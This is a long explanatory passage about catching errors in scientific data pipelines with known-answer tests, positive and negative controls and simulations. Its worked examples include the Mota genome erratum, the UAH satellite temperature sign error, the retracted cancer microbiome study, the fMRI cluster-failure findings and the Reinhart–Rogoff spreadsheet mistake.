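The script could have passed the check on macOS Mavericks and then given wrong results after the laboratory moved to Mojave, even if nobody had changed the code. Apple replaced the Mac's file system between the two versions, which is probably why the file order changed. Laboratories therefore need to repeat the check after every update to the operating system, the programming language or any other program in the pipeline.

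### Running the examples on a second system

The Hawaiʻi team ran the faulty script itself, so their comparison is direct evidence that running it on a second system would have exposed the fault. The same check would probably also have exposed it in August 2013, the date on Willoughby's script. On 31 July that year, Morris (2013), in *Dir.glob should return sorted file list*, complained that a similar function in Ruby returned sorted files on a Mac but not on Ubuntu.

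The check can still pass by luck. If the system lists the files in an effectively random order, the chance that all the pairs are correct is 1 in 2 for two conformers, 1 in 6 for three and 1 in 120 for five. A rigid molecule with a single conformer would always pass, and so would one whose conformers all have the same energy, because their weights would be equal. A good test molecule therefore has at least five conformers with clearly different energies and shifts.

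The tolerance must also be small. A 1% tolerance would allow a difference of 1.7 from the correct value of 173.2, so all four systems would pass. The calculation involves no random numbers, so the results should agree to the last printed digit.

Comparing results from two computers can show that something is wrong, but not which result is right. It also misses any error that affects both, such as a wrong gas constant. The stored answer should therefore come from a separate calculation, like the hand calculation for the three conformers above.

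Programmers can also look for this fault on a single computer by shuffling the list of files and checking that the answer stays the same. In a Python developers' forum thread about the Vice article, one contributor suggested that reversing the list at random would be just as good and much less work. Reversal would not have caught this fault. The script gets all its files in one list, so reversing it reverses the energy files and the shift files together and keeps every pair intact, whereas a full shuffle would break up the pairs.

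### Repairing the script

Bhandari Neupane and colleagues added a line that sorts the files before pairing them, and a function that warns the user if the files may not match. They tested the new version on Windows, macOS and Linux with different versions of Python and got consistent results. *Nature Protocols* published an *Addendum* to the original guide in July 2020.

Sorting alone would not have been enough. Suppose the energy file for conformer 2 and the shift file for conformer 3 are both missing. The sorted energy files are 1 and 3, and the sorted shift files are 1 and 2. Because the lists are equally long, the original script would run and combine the energy of conformer 3 with the shifts of conformer 2. If only one file were missing, the lists would differ in length and the script would crash, which is safer. A contributor to the Python thread recommended matching each file to its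 partner by name, which avoids both problems.

The developers decided not to make glob sort its results. In one contributor's quick test, sorting slowed the function by about 4% at most, but others argued that it would encourage programmers to expect sorted lists from functions that don't provide them.

### The Mota genome

In 2015 geneticists published the genome of a man who lived in the Ethiopian highlands about 4,500 years ago. They named him Mota after the cave where archaeologists found his remains. Earlier studies had shown that people from West Eurasia (roughly Europe and the Middle East) moved into East Africa about 3,000 years ago. Mota lived before that migration, so his genome could serve as a baseline for African ancestry before this mixing.

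Using this baseline, *Ancient Ethiopian genome reveals extensive Eurasian admixture throughout the African continent* (Gallego Llorente, Jones and colleagues, 2015) reported much more Eurasian ancestry than earlier studies had. In most African populations, an additional 4–7% of the genome appeared to come from Eurasia. The figures were 7% for the Yoruba of West Africa and 6% for the Mbuti of Central Africa. Geneticists often use both groups as examples of people with little or no Eurasian ancestry.

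### The conversion step that nobody ran

Geneticists record a person's DNA by comparing it with the human reference genome, a standard sequence. At positions where people differ, each copy of a person's DNA has either the reference letter or an alternative letter. People inherit one copy from each parent, so they can have two reference letters, one of each, or two alternative letters.

The team read Mota's DNA letters with samtools version 0.1.19, then used PLINK to merge the results with data on present-day populations. Nobody ran the script needed to make the samtools file compatible with PLINK, so every position where both of Mota's letters matched the reference genome counted as missing data.

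Data missing at random do little harm, because they only make the result less precise. Here the data were missing because of what they contained, as if an opinion poll had recorded supporters of one party as "no answer". At every position that remained, Mota had at least one letter that differed from the reference genome, so he seemed much less like it than he really was.

A simplified example shows how this creates false Eurasian ancestry. It compares one DNA letter per position from Mota, a Yoruba person and a Eurasian, counting only the positions where Mota and the Yoruba person differ. If the Yoruba person has no Eurasian ancestry, the Eurasian should match Mota and the Yoruba person equally often.

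| Mota | Yoruba person | Eurasian | Positions | Eurasian matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | Alternative | Reference | 300 | Mota |
| Reference | Alternative | Alternative | 200 | Yoruba person |
| Alternative | Reference | Reference | 300 | Yoruba person |
| Alternative | Reference | Alternative | 200 | Mota |

With all the data, the Eurasian matches each African at 500 positions. The fault removes the first two rows, leaving 300 matches with the Yoruba person and 200 with Mota. The Yoruba person then seems to share extra DNA with Eurasians, which looks like Eurasian ancestry. This happens because the reference letter is usually the more common one, so the Eurasian is more likely to have it.

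The real analysis used both letters at each position, so it kept positions where Mota had one of each kind, and it estimated ancestry with a more complicated statistic. The bias still works in the same direction, and it affects every population compared with Mota, which would explain why Eurasian ancestry seemed to appear across Africa.

### The correction and what survived

The team announced the error in January 2016. They had received help from the Harvard geneticist David Reich and his colleagues, according to Anthromadness' *The Mota Mistake* (2016), a blog post that quotes the team's note. The raw DNA data and the processed files were public, so other researchers could repeat the analysis. *Science* published the formal erratum by Gallego Llorente and colleagues (2016) in February.

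The main finding still held. A large migration had reached East Africa, and the migrants were closely related to the early farmers who had settled Europe thousands of years earlier. But the team withdrew the claim that the migration had affected populations across the whole continent, including the Yoruba and Mbuti. In the paper's title, they changed "throughout the African continent" to "in Eastern Africa".

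The original claim had already spread. In *We are not all Neanderthal* (2016), on the blog Why Evolution Is True, a lecturer wrote that he had changed a first-year lecture because of it. He had also told public audiences that everybody, including people of Afro-Caribbean origin, has Neanderthal DNA because Eurasian migrants had brought it to Africa. He took this back after the erratum.

### A negative control that the fault helped to pass

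The 2015 paper included a sensible check. Mota lived before the migration, so he should have had no West Eurasian ancestry, and the team found none, "as expected".

This was a negative control, and Mota's data went through the faulty merge. But the merge removed his reference letters, which made him look less Eurasian, as the table shows, and so moved the result towards what the team expected. The control could have detected a problem such as contamination with modern European DNA, but not the missing conversion.

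### Sending a present-day genome through the same steps

A better check would have used a present-day person whose ancestry is known. The analyst would take DNA sequences from a Yoruba person, read the letters with the same version of samtools, merge them with the same population data and use this person instead of Mota as the baseline. Other Yoruba people should then show no extra Eurasian ancestry. With the conversion missing, they would show some, as they do in the table. A second Yoruba person could replace Mota there without changing the numbers.

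This conclusion is based on how the fault works, not on a test. The size of the false signal in real data is uncertain, although the 6–7% in the original paper suggests that it would be noticeable.

The analyst can make the check much more sensitive by choosing a person who is also in the population data. That person's letters are then known from a separate measurement, and the analyst can compare the two records position by position. If the alternative letter has a frequency of 30% at a typical position, the chance of having two reference letters there is 0.7 × 0.7 = 49%. The fault would therefore delete about half the record, which the analyst would notice without a statistical test.

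Counting the missing positions in Mota's own data might have been enough to reveal the error. The team had read each position 12.5 times on average, so only a small share of positions should have been missing. But many ancient genomes are badly preserved and have large gaps, so an analyst used to them might not find a half-empty file suspicious.

### Why the control must take the same route

The population data included many Yoruba people, but these controls of known ancestry did not expose the fault. Their data were already in a format that PLINK could use, so they did not go through the conversion step, where the error occurred.

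A control run through the same programs can still fail to reveal a skipped step if the analyst processes it separately. An analyst who forgot the conversion script for the real sample may remember it when running the control a month later, and the control would then pass even though the real sample's result was wrong. The safest approach is to put both samples in the same folder and process them with a single command, so that any step missing for one is missing for the other.

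A test file with three positions, one for each possible combination of letters, would be enough to check the conversion itself. All three should still be there after the merge, but only two would remain if the conversion were missing. The choice of positions matters, as the choice of intensities did for the MsbA converter, because a file that listed only positions where the person differs from the reference would pass even without the conversion.

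An unmodified present-day genome cannot test how the pipeline handles old DNA. DNA decays after death, which breaks it into short pieces and changes some of its letters, and a fresh sample has neither problem. The analyst would have to cut the modern sequences into short pieces and add similar damage before running them.

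## Checking corrections and normalisation: satellite temperatures, cancer microbes and brain scans

The error in the Mota study happened because nobody ran a conversion step. Steps that do run can also introduce errors, especially if their purpose is to change the data. Scientists routinely correct measurements for known distortions, such as an instrument that reads too high. They also *normalise* data, which means putting measurements from different laboratories or machines on a common scale.

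A faulty correction can be worse than none. Suppose you weigh yourself in clothes that weigh 2 kg. Subtracting 2 kg from the reading gives your true weight, but adding it by mistake doubles the error to 4 kg. A mistake like this hid part of the warming in a satellite temperature record. Other faulty corrections made tumours appear to contain microbes they did not contain and made brain scans show activity that was not there.

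### Why satellites need a time-of-day correction

Since late 1978, American weather satellites have measured microwaves given off by oxygen in the air, which scientists use to calculate the temperature of thick layers of the atmosphere. John Christy and Roy Spencer of the University of Alabama in Huntsville (UAH) created the first climate record from these measurements in 1990. For years, their record showed less warming in the lowest few kilometres of the atmosphere than thermometers showed on the ground. Climate models predicted that in the tropics the air above would warm more than the surface, so people who doubted the models often cited the UAH record.

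The satellites pass over the poles and should cross the equator at the same local times every day, but their orbits drift. Christy (2003) describes a typical satellite that crosses at 2 pm and 2 am when it is new, and at 5 pm and 5 am three or four years later. The air usually cools between 2 and 5, both in the afternoon and at night, so the satellite would record a cooling trend even if the climate had not changed.

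Mears, Forest and colleagues report in *Temperature Trends in the Lower Atmosphere* that averaging the two daily passes removes most of this effect. The passes are 12 hours apart, so if temperatures followed a smooth 24-hour wave, the deviations above and below the daily average would cancel. Real temperatures don't follow a perfect wave, so scientists have to correct for what is left.

Christy and Spencer estimated the correction from the satellite's own data. The instrument scans from side to side, and on the northward pass, local time is on average about 40 minutes later to the right of its path than to the left. If the right side is warmer, the air must be warming at that time of day. Dividing the temperature difference by the time difference gives the rate of warming.

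### How the correction got the wrong sign

Carl Mears and Frank Wentz, of the company Remote Sensing Systems (RSS) in California, reported the error in *Science* in August 2005. Their paper *A New Lower Tropospheric Temperature Dataset Using Microwave Sounding Unit Measurements* explains how it arose.

The outermost views in each scan look through the air at a slant and therefore pick up more of the upper atmosphere. To isolate the lowest layer, scientists combine them with the views just inside them:

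temperature of the lowest layer = 4 × (average of the inner two views) − 3 × (average of the outer two views)

But the four views on one side also differ in local time by up to 25 minutes. Mears and Wentz imagined an atmosphere that warms by 1 °C an hour at every height. The table gives temperatures for the left side of the scan, relative to the point directly below the satellite.

| Left-hand views | Minutes earlier than the centre | Relative temperature (°C) | Multiplied by | Contribution (°C) |
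|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inner two | 14.0 | −0.23 | 4 | −0.93 |
| Outer two | 30.4 | −0.51 | −3 | +1.52 |
| Total | | | | +0.59 |

The left side is about 20 minutes behind the centre, so it should be about 0.33 °C cooler. The formula instead gives a value about 0.6 °C warmer, because it subtracts the coolest views. (Mears and Wentz give 0.61 °C; the small difference from the table is probably rounding.) On the right side, both signs are reversed. With the UAH method, the air would therefore have appeared to be cooling by nearly 2 °C an hour when it was warming by 1 °C an hour.

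They also tried a daily cycle that affected only the ground. The correction then had the right sign but was about a third of the proper size. Most places on Earth lie between these two cases. RealClimate's *More satellite stuff* (2005), a blog post by climate scientists, calls the fault a simple sign error. That description fits the tropics, but elsewhere the correction may have been too small rather than reversed.

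### The warming trend before and after

Mears and Wentz compared the two UAH versions with their own record, which starts from the same satellite data. The trends are in °C per decade.

| Record | Whole globe | Tropics |
|---|---|---|
| UAH with the error (version 5.1) | 0.087 | −0.015 |
| UAH corrected (version 5.2) | 0.125 | 0.051 |
| RSS | 0.192 | 0.153 |

The repair raised the global trend by more than 40% and turned a slight cooling in the tropics into warming. Climate Audit's *Satellite Measurements* (2005) reproduces the UAH team's notice, which gives a trend of 0.123 °C per decade up to July 2005, an increase of 0.035 °C per decade.

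Christy and Spencer accepted the finding at once. They thanked Mears and Wentz in a letter to *Science*, which Christy (2006) included in testimony to the US Congress, and noted that the change was within their published margin of ±0.05 °C per decade. RealClimate replied that such a margin does not allow for outright mistakes. Both points are correct, but the second matters more to anyone who used the tropical figures, because the sign of the tropical trend changed.

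The error came to light because the UAH team had shared the relevant part of their code and the correction values. Christy told Congress that sharing this had been personally difficult because it exposed the team to criticism. Spencer wrote in an article excerpted on the blog Antigreen (2005) that Mears and Wentz had privately convinced the team with a demonstration based on "simple algebra".

Christy and Spencer had introduced the error about seven years earlier, in 1998, while fixing a fault, found by other researchers, in how they accounted for satellites losing height. According to RealClimate, the two changes were large and had opposite effects, so the trend hardly moved. As with OPERA's cable and clock, one error made the other harder to see.

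The UAH team had also compared their record with weather balloons. After the repair they repeated the comparison and reported that the agreement was still exceptionally good. Two balloon specialists, Sherwood and Lanzante, pointed out that the balloons had supposedly agreed with the faulty version too. In their letter, Christy and Spencer put the difference between balloon and satellite trends at less than 0.03 °C per decade for 26 stations. The repair changed the global trend by only 0.035 °C per decade, and almost all of the change was in the tropics, so a comparison of stations from the tropics to the poles was unlikely to detect it.

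Finding the error did not prove that the RSS record was right. RSS took its daily cycle from a climate model, and Mears and colleagues acknowledge that models often represent this cycle poorly. They estimate that the RSS trend could be wrong by 0.09 °C per decade, which is more than the remaining gap between the two records.

### A simulated daily cycle with a known trend

Mears and Wentz's imaginary atmosphere is a known-answer check on one step. To check the whole calculation, an analyst can simulate several years of measurements with a known warming trend, a known daily cycle and a drifting satellite.

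Suppose the simulated climate warms by 0.08 °C in four years, while the drift towards evening lowers the measured temperature by 0.05 °C.

- Without a correction, the result is 0.08 − 0.05 = 0.03 °C of warming.
- With the right correction, it is 0.03 + 0.05 = 0.08 °C of warming.
- With the sign reversed, it is 0.03 − 0.05 = −0.02 °C, which is a cooling.

The analyst has to simulate each view separately, at its own local time. The fault was in how the formula combined the views, so a simulation that supplied a single, already combined temperature for each side would not detect it.

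The shape of the daily cycle matters too. With a smooth 24-hour wave, the obvious choice, the check would pass even if the correction's sign were reversed. The wave rises on one pass and falls equally fast on the other, so averaging the two passes would cancel both the wave and the faulty corrections. A cycle that rises quickly in the morning and falls slowly at night would avoid this.

The simulated cycle should also differ between heights. If it affected only the ground, the correction would have the right sign but only a third of the proper size, so an analyst who checked only the sign would miss the error.

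Even an otherwise good simulation would miss a second weakness if its satellite flew perfectly level. Mears and Wentz found that comparing the left and right sides works only if the satellite's tilt is known more than ten times as accurately as its specifications require.

The UAH correction for a thicker layer of air was large between 45 and 60 degrees south. That region is mostly open ocean, where the temperature hardly changes between day and night, so the correction there should have been close to zero. A map of the correction would have shown the problem without any simulation.

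### A microbial signature for almost every cancer

In 2020 Gregory Poore, Rob Knight and colleagues reported in *Nature* that different cancers contain different mixtures of microbes. They used 17,625 samples from The Cancer Genome Atlas, a large American collection of genetic data from tumours, healthy tissue and blood. Thirty-two of the 33 cancer types had a distinctive microbial signature. Computer models called *classifiers* recognised most types with 95% to 100% accuracy. For 20 types the team also built signatures from microbial DNA in patients' blood, which raised hopes of a new blood test.

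Biologists already knew that a few microbes cause cancer, such as *Helicobacter pylori* in the stomach. But in *Major data analysis errors invalidate cancer microbiome findings*, Gihawi, Ge and colleagues (2023) were troubled that the classifiers relied on some microbes that lived only in the sea, on plants or in extreme environments, and that nobody had ever found in people. They reanalysed the data and found two separate faults.

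### Human DNA counted as bacteria

A sequencing machine reads DNA in short pieces, called *reads*. Nearly all the reads from a tumour are human. Poore's team kept only the reads that earlier researchers had failed to match to the human genome, and compared them with a database of 59,974 microbial genomes.

Matching is imperfect, so many of the leftover reads were still human. Gihawi and colleagues compared these reads with a newer, more complete human genome and found between 1.4 and 3.3 million human reads per sample in the three cancers they examined.

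These reads should not have matched any microbe, but many published bacterial genomes are drafts that contain stray pieces of human DNA. The database included such drafts but not the human genome, so a human read's best match could be a piece of human DNA labelled as bacterial.

The table shows the average number of reads per bladder cancer sample for the three most common groups of bacteria in the 2020 study. For the recount, Gihawi and colleagues used finished bacterial genomes and added the human genome to the database.

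| Bacteria | 2020 study | Recount |
|---|---|---|
| *Streptococcus* | 560,000 | 36 |
| *Mycobacterium* | 411,000 | 6 |
| *Staphylococcus* | 241,000 | 266 |

To confirm the cause, they took one bladder tumour and compared its leftover reads with a database containing only *Streptococcus* genomes, including drafts. About 1.43 million pairs of reads matched, and 98.1% of the matching reads were human. When they added the human genome to the database, the number of matches fell to 10,792.

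A later recount of 5,734 samples, *Comprehensive analysis of microbial content in whole-genome sequencing samples*, also found that the earlier figures were often more than 1,000 times too high.

### How the normalisation revealed the type of cancer

Human reads misidentified as bacteria would not alone explain such accurate classifiers, since they were present in every type of cancer. The second fault was in the normalisation, in which Poore's team adjusted the counts to remove differences caused by how hospitals and laboratories handle samples. The adjustment gave samples of the same cancer similar values, even when there was nothing to adjust.

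For example, only one of the 17,625 samples contained any reads from *Hepandensovirus*, a group of viruses that infect shrimp, and that sample had only two. After normalisation, 71 of the 79 samples of a rare adrenal cancer had the same value for the virus, 3.078874655. Only 77 samples of any other kind had a value that low. A classifier could therefore use the virus to help recognise the adrenal cancer, even though none of that cancer's samples contained it. The virus was the most important feature in the classifier for that cancer, even with the team's most strictly cleaned data.

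Gihawi and colleagues then selected 12,803 tumours and 66 microbes for which every original count was zero, and looked up the values that the 2020 normalisation had given those zeros. They used Poore's code to train a classifier on those values for each of 32 cancers.

The original counts contained no information, so the classifiers should have done no better than guessing. Instead, the median classifier recognised 94% of the tumours of its own type and correctly rejected 90% of the others. By one common measure of accuracy, 14 of the 32 classifiers were at least as good as those in the 2020 paper.

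Gihawi and colleagues could not say exactly where the normalisation went wrong. They suspect that it was *supervised*, meaning that the program used each sample's group to preserve real differences. A school might similarly adjust exam marks for strict and lenient examiners, using a program that takes each pupil's class as an input. If the program gives every blank paper from one class a 3.1 and every blank paper from another a 3.4, the marks identify the class even though the pupils wrote nothing.

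### The authors' defence and the retraction

Poore's team defended their conclusions in *Robustness of cancer microbiome signals over a broad range of methodological variation*, which argues that the signals persist when the methods change and cites an independent set of samples in which researchers had found similar differences between cancers. According to *Demography-dependent variability in the human tumor mycobiome*, the team also refined its methods in a later study of fungi in tumours and maintained that this work had dealt with the criticisms.

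*Nature* retracted the 2020 paper in 2024, after more than a dozen other studies had used its data. A different method or new samples might show that some cancers have their own microbes, but that would not validate classifiers that work equally well on zeros.

The retraction also does not mean that tumours contain no bacteria. *Systematic evaluation of TCGA tumor microbiota reveals context-dependent reliability*, published in 2026, found that many reported links in the same collection were unreliable but some held up. Its authors traced one of these to *Streptococcus anginosus* and showed in the laboratory that this bacterium makes oral cancer cells grow faster.

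### Human-only DNA and a microbe with no reads

A sample that contains only human DNA is a negative control for the first fault, because the pipeline should find almost no bacteria in it. The DNA has to come from a real person, whose genome includes stretches missing from the reference genome that the pipeline uses to remove human reads. Human cells grown in sterile conditions would be a good source. If an analyst cut up the reference genome instead, the pipeline would remove nearly every piece and the check would pass despite the fault.

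This check would almost certainly have exposed the fault. Nobody ran it on the original pipeline, but the single bladder tumour provides similar evidence, since nearly all its supposed *Streptococcus* reads were human. Some bacterial reads from dust or laboratory chemicals would be normal, so the analyst should allow for perhaps a few hundred, but the fault produced hundreds of thousands.

An analyst can test the normalisation by adding an invented microbe with zero reads in every sample, like the gene TEST planted in a gene list. After normalisation, this microbe should be useless for telling cancers apart. Adding it to the real data is better than normalising a table of zeros, because the program may calculate its adjustments from the other microbes. The evidence for this check is direct, because Gihawi and colleagues used zeros that were normalised alongside the real counts in the original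 analysis.

Another check is to shuffle the cancer types among the samples at random before the normalisation, then see whether a classifier can predict the shuffled labels. It should fail, but it will succeed if the normalisation writes the labels into the data. Shuffling after the normalisation would miss this fault, because the classifier would then fail as expected.

The usual safeguard of testing a classifier on samples not used to train it would not have helped. Those samples had been through the same normalisation, so they carried the same marks.

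### Brain scans of people doing nothing

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks changes in blood oxygen, which rise and fall with brain activity. A scan divides the brain into roughly 100,000 small cubes called *voxels*. Researchers usually alternate a task with rest, then look for voxels whose signal changes on the same schedule.

Testing so many voxels produces many false alarms. If each has a 1% chance of passing by accident, about 1,000 will pass in a brain that is not responding. One common correction counts only clusters of neighbouring voxels that pass together. The software sets a minimum cluster size so that chance alone would produce one or more clusters that large in only 5% of studies.

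In *Cluster failure* (2016), Anders Eklund, Thomas Nichols and Hans Knutsson tested this correction on public scans of 499 healthy people resting in the scanner. They invented timetables for tasks that nobody had performed, some with long blocks and some with brief events. They then analysed random groups of these people with the three most popular packages, SPM, FSL and AFNI, running nearly three million group analyses.

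About 5% of these analyses should have found activity. With some settings, up to 70% did.

The result depended heavily on the first threshold, which each voxel must pass to join a cluster. False-positive rates were much too high at a threshold of 1% and far closer to 5% at the stricter 0.1%. *Analysis of family‐wise error rates in statistical parametric mapping* argues that the cluster method fails only with a lenient threshold and that specialists already knew this. It also notes that a correction based on the height of the strongest signal, instead of cluster size, gave acceptable results. Although specialists knew of the problem, many researchers were still using the lenient threshold.

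Noise in neighbouring voxels tends to rise and fall together, and the main cause was the software's assumption that this similarity fades quickly with distance. In real brains it extends further, so chance produces larger clusters than the software predicts.

AFNI also had a bug that went unnoticed for 15 years. The program that calculated the minimum cluster size searched too small an area, so it underestimated how large a chance cluster could be. The developers fixed the bug in 2015, while Eklund's team was preparing the paper, but the false-positive rates remained too high because the assumption about noise was still wrong.

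### How many brain studies were affected

The 2016 paper said its results cast doubt on about 40,000 studies, and newspapers widely repeated the figure. That was roughly every fMRI study ever published, and most had not used the faulty combination of method and threshold. The authors issued a correction removing the number, and Nichols estimated on his blog that about 3,500 studies were affected. *Cluster failure revisited* (Eklund, Knutsson and Nichols, 2018) put the share at 10% or more of the fMRI literature.

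An affected study's conclusions may still be correct. A large, strong cluster would remain significant with a proper correction, but one that barely reached significance might not. Finding out how many conclusions would change requires reanalysing the studies, and the original scans for most of them are not public.

Some critics objected that everyone in a group had the same invented timetable, so anything that happened at the same point in every scan could look like a response to the task. Eklund and colleagues therefore repeated the tests with timetables that differed from person to person, and their main conclusion did not change.

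### Why resting scans worked as a test

Testing the software on computer-generated noise would probably have missed the main fault, because noise generated under the software's own assumption produces the expected false-positive rate of about 5%. Resting scans do not depend on that assumption because their noise comes from real brains and scanners. The AFNI bug did not depend on what real noise looks like, so artificial noise might have revealed it, provided that the tester did not use the faulty program to set the expected answer.

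One resting scan analysis is not enough to tell whether a program's false-positive rate is too high. Even at a rate of 70%, a single analysis has a 30% chance of finding nothing, and a correct program still produces a false positive 5% of the time. The analyst therefore has to repeat the test and count the false positives.

With 1,000 analyses, the standard error of a 5% rate is √(0.05 × 0.95 / 1,000), or about 0.7 percentage points. A correct program should nearly always give a rate between 3.6% and 6.4%, so the analyst can use this range as the tolerance. With only 20 analyses, a correct program would produce one false alarm on average and a program with a 10% rate would produce two, a difference too small to notice.

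### What inputs with and without an effect reveal

The cancer and brain-scan faults created false signals, so negative controls were the right way to find them. Both analyses could easily have passed a positive control. If an analyst had added *Streptococcus* DNA to a tumour sample, the cancer pipeline would have reported *Streptococcus*, as it did for almost every sample. Software that finds too much activity in resting brains will also find activity that has been added to the data.

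A positive control is more useful if the analyst compares the number of reads added with the number counted. If the analyst adds 1,000 *Streptococcus* reads to a sample, the count should be about 1,000. A count of 561,000 would reveal that human reads were being counted as *Streptococcus*.

Negative controls have the opposite weakness, because they cannot detect a correction that removes real effects. Suppose one hospital supplies only lung tumours, with an average of 30 bacterial reads, and another supplies only bladder tumours, with an average of 10. A program that removes every difference between the hospitals will set both averages to 20, erasing the real difference between the cancers. The program gives the right answer when the input contains no difference, so only a test with a known difference added to the data would expose the fault.

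| Fault | Input with a known effect | Input with no effect |
|---|---|---|
| Time-of-day correction with the wrong sign | Detects it if the input includes a realistic daily cycle | Detects it on the same condition |
| Human DNA counted as bacteria | Misses it unless the analyst compares amounts | Detects it with human-only DNA |
| Normalisation that reveals the cancer type | Probably misses it | Detects it with a microbe that has no reads |
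| Minimum cluster size too small | Misses it | Detects it with many resting scans |
| Correction that removes real differences | Detects it | Misses it |

For the satellites, "no effect" means a climate with no warming or cooling trend. The simulated temperature still has to vary between day and night. If it were constant, the left and right sides of the scan would always agree, the correction would be zero, and reversing its sign would change nothing. To test a correction, the input has to contain the distortion that the correction is supposed to remove.

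## Checking the final calculation: the Reinhart–Rogoff spreadsheet and a climate-damage estimate

After analysts have measured, labelled and corrected their data, they can still make a mistake in the final calculation, which is often a simple sum or average. If a supermarket till left the last five items off a long bill, the total would still look ordinary, and few customers would add it up again.

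A spreadsheet mistake of this kind affected a famous 2010 paper on government debt. A 2024 estimate of the economic damage from climate change depended heavily on faulty data from one country. In both cases the researchers and their critics also argued about which parts of the analysis were mistakes and which were legitimate choices.

### The claim about debt above 90% of GDP

In "Growth in a Time of Debt", the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff compared government debt with economic growth in 20 rich countries. They sorted each country's years into four groups by debt as a share of GDP (the value of everything a country produces in a year) and averaged the growth in each group. For 1946–2009, growth averaged 4.1% a year in the group with the least debt and 2.8% in each of the two middle groups. Where debt exceeded 90% of GDP, the average was −0.1%, so economies seemed to stop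 growing.

The paper appeared while governments were arguing about whether to cut spending after the 2008 financial crisis. Herndon, Ash and Pollin (2013) note in *Does high public debt consistently stifle economic growth?* that a budget plan passed by the US House of Representatives cited the Reinhart–Rogoff paper as its only evidence on how high debt affects growth.

For a course assignment, Thomas Herndon, a graduate student at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, tried to reproduce Reinhart and Rogoff's figures. According to *Response to Charges Concerning the Herndon/Ash/Pollin Replication* (Pollin, 2014), he could not do it with the data they had posted online and asked them three times for more detail. Reinhart sent him the working spreadsheet on 4 April 2013. Eleven days later, Herndon and his teachers Michael Ash and Robert Pollin posted the first version of their critique.

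### Fifteen rows instead of twenty

The spreadsheet listed the countries in reverse alphabetical order in rows 30 to 49. The formula for the average covered only rows 30 to 44, so it left out Denmark, Canada, Belgium, Austria and Australia.

Only Belgium's absence affected the figure of −0.1%. Austria and Denmark never had debt above 90% of GDP in this period, and Reinhart and Rogoff had already left out the years when Australia and Canada did. Seven countries remained:

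| Country | Years counted | Average growth (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Greece | 19 | 2.9 |
| Ireland | 7 | 2.4 |
| Italy | 10 | 1.0 |
| Japan | 11 | 0.7 |
| New Zealand | 1 | −7.9 |
| United Kingdom | 19 | 2.4 |
| United States | 4 | −2.0 |

Belgium had 25 years of high debt, more than any other country, and grew by 2.6% a year on average.

- Published result: (2.9 + 2.4 + 1.0 + 0.7 − 7.9 + 2.4 − 2.0) / 7 = −0.5 / 7 = −0.1%.
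- With Belgium: (−0.5 + 2.6) / 8 = 2.1 / 8 = 0.3%.

Anybody who repaired only the formula would still have seen growth almost vanish above 90%.

### How the average fell from 2.2% to −0.1%

Herndon and colleagues calculated an average of 2.2% for the same group. Besides the formula, three things separated their figure from the published one:

- **Excluded years.** Reinhart and Rogoff left out some years just after the Second World War for Australia, Canada and New Zealand. New Zealand's economy grew by 7.7%, 11.9%, −9.9% and 10.8% in the four years they dropped. Only 1951 was left, when it shrank by 7.6%.
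- **Equal weight for each country.** They averaged each country's years first and then averaged the countries, so one year in New Zealand counted as much as 19 years in the United Kingdom. Herndon and colleagues gave every year the same weight.
- **A copying slip.** New Zealand's −7.6% became −7.9% on the way to the summary sheet.

Herndon and colleagues recalculated the average with each combination of the first two and the formula error, and then added the copying slip:

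| What the calculation includes | Average growth above 90% |
|---|---|
| All data, with equal weight for each year | 2.2% |
| Formula error only | 1.9% |
| Excluded years only | 1.9% |
| Equal country weights only | 1.9% |
| Formula error and excluded years | 1.7% |
| Formula error and equal country weights | 1.4% |
| Excluded years and equal country weights | 0.3% |
| All three | 0.0% |
| All three and the copying slip | −0.1% |

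The formula error, the excluded years and the country weights each lower the average by 0.3 percentage points on their own, but together they lower it by 2.2 points, mainly because of New Zealand. With all five of its high-debt years included, New Zealand averages 2.6%, so giving it the same weight as other countries has little effect on the result. With only 1951 included, it averages −7.6%. Weighting countries equally then makes that one year an eighth of the overall average instead of 1/96, so it lowers the result much more.

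The formula error lowers the average by 0.2 to 0.5 points, depending on the other choices. The copying slip lowered it by only 0.3 / 7 = 0.04 points, just enough to turn a rounded 0.0% into −0.1%.

### Which criticisms the authors accepted

Reinhart and Rogoff responded within days. In a technical appendix to a newspaper article, *Reinhart and Rogoff* (2013), they accepted the formula error but wrote that they "adamantly deny the other accusations". They also pointed to their medians. The median is the middle value, so one extreme country affects it less than it affects the average. Their published median growth rate was 1.6% when debt was above 90% of GDP, compared with 2.9% in the next group down. They said they had only ever used the median in public, and had described the difference as about one percentage point.

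The formula error had also affected the medians. *Errata* (Reinhart and Rogoff, 2013) gave a corrected median of 1.9%, which left a gap of exactly one percentage point, so their public claim still held. It held up less well with a different historical series for New Zealand, which raised the median to 2.5% and shrank the gap to 0.4 percentage points.

Rogoff (2013), in *FAQ on Herndon, Ash and Pollin's Critique*, argued that weighting countries equally is normal in international finance, that it prevents one country's peculiarities or data errors from dominating, and that it allows for successive years in the same country tending to be alike. Herndon and colleagues concede that this similarity between years could justify giving the United Kingdom less than 19 times New Zealand's weight, but they object that the 2010 paper never made the argument. Both methods are defensible in general, but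 here equal weighting gave a single bad year in New Zealand a seventh of the total weight, which is the kind of dominance Rogoff wanted to avoid.

The excluded years are harder to judge. Rogoff says that he and Reinhart left out observations when they still had doubts about the data. They also left out about two decades when Spain had low debt and fast growth, even though including those years would have strengthened their case. Herndon and colleagues reply that for 1946–49 the pair kept the United States, whose economy shrank in three of those four years, but left out countries that had grown quickly after the war.

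After seeing the criticisms, Reinhart and Rogoff corrected the formula but kept the weights, so the weights were a deliberate choice, unlike the formula error. By their own account, leaving out some of the New Zealand data was also a mistake. Herndon and colleagues had called the missing years a deliberate exclusion, but Reinhart and Rogoff added 1948 and 1949 in their errata as a "coding correction", because their summary table had listed those years as included.

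### Testing an average with made-up numbers

An analyst can easily check a spreadsheet formula by copying the sheet, replacing the 20 countries' figures with numbers whose average is known, and comparing the formula's result with that average. Whether this check catches an error depends on the numbers chosen.

| Numbers in the 20 rows | Correct average | Average of the first 15 rows |
|---|---|---|
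| 3 in every row | 3 | 3 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, repeated four times | 3 | 3 |
| 1 to 20 in order | 10.5 | 8.0 |

A column of identical values passes because the missing rows are the same as the others. The repeated pattern also passes, although it looks like a better test, because its last five rows have the same average as the first fifteen. The numbers 1 to 20 expose the fault because the missing rows contain the largest values, so the average comes out 2.5 too low, which is far too much to be rounding.

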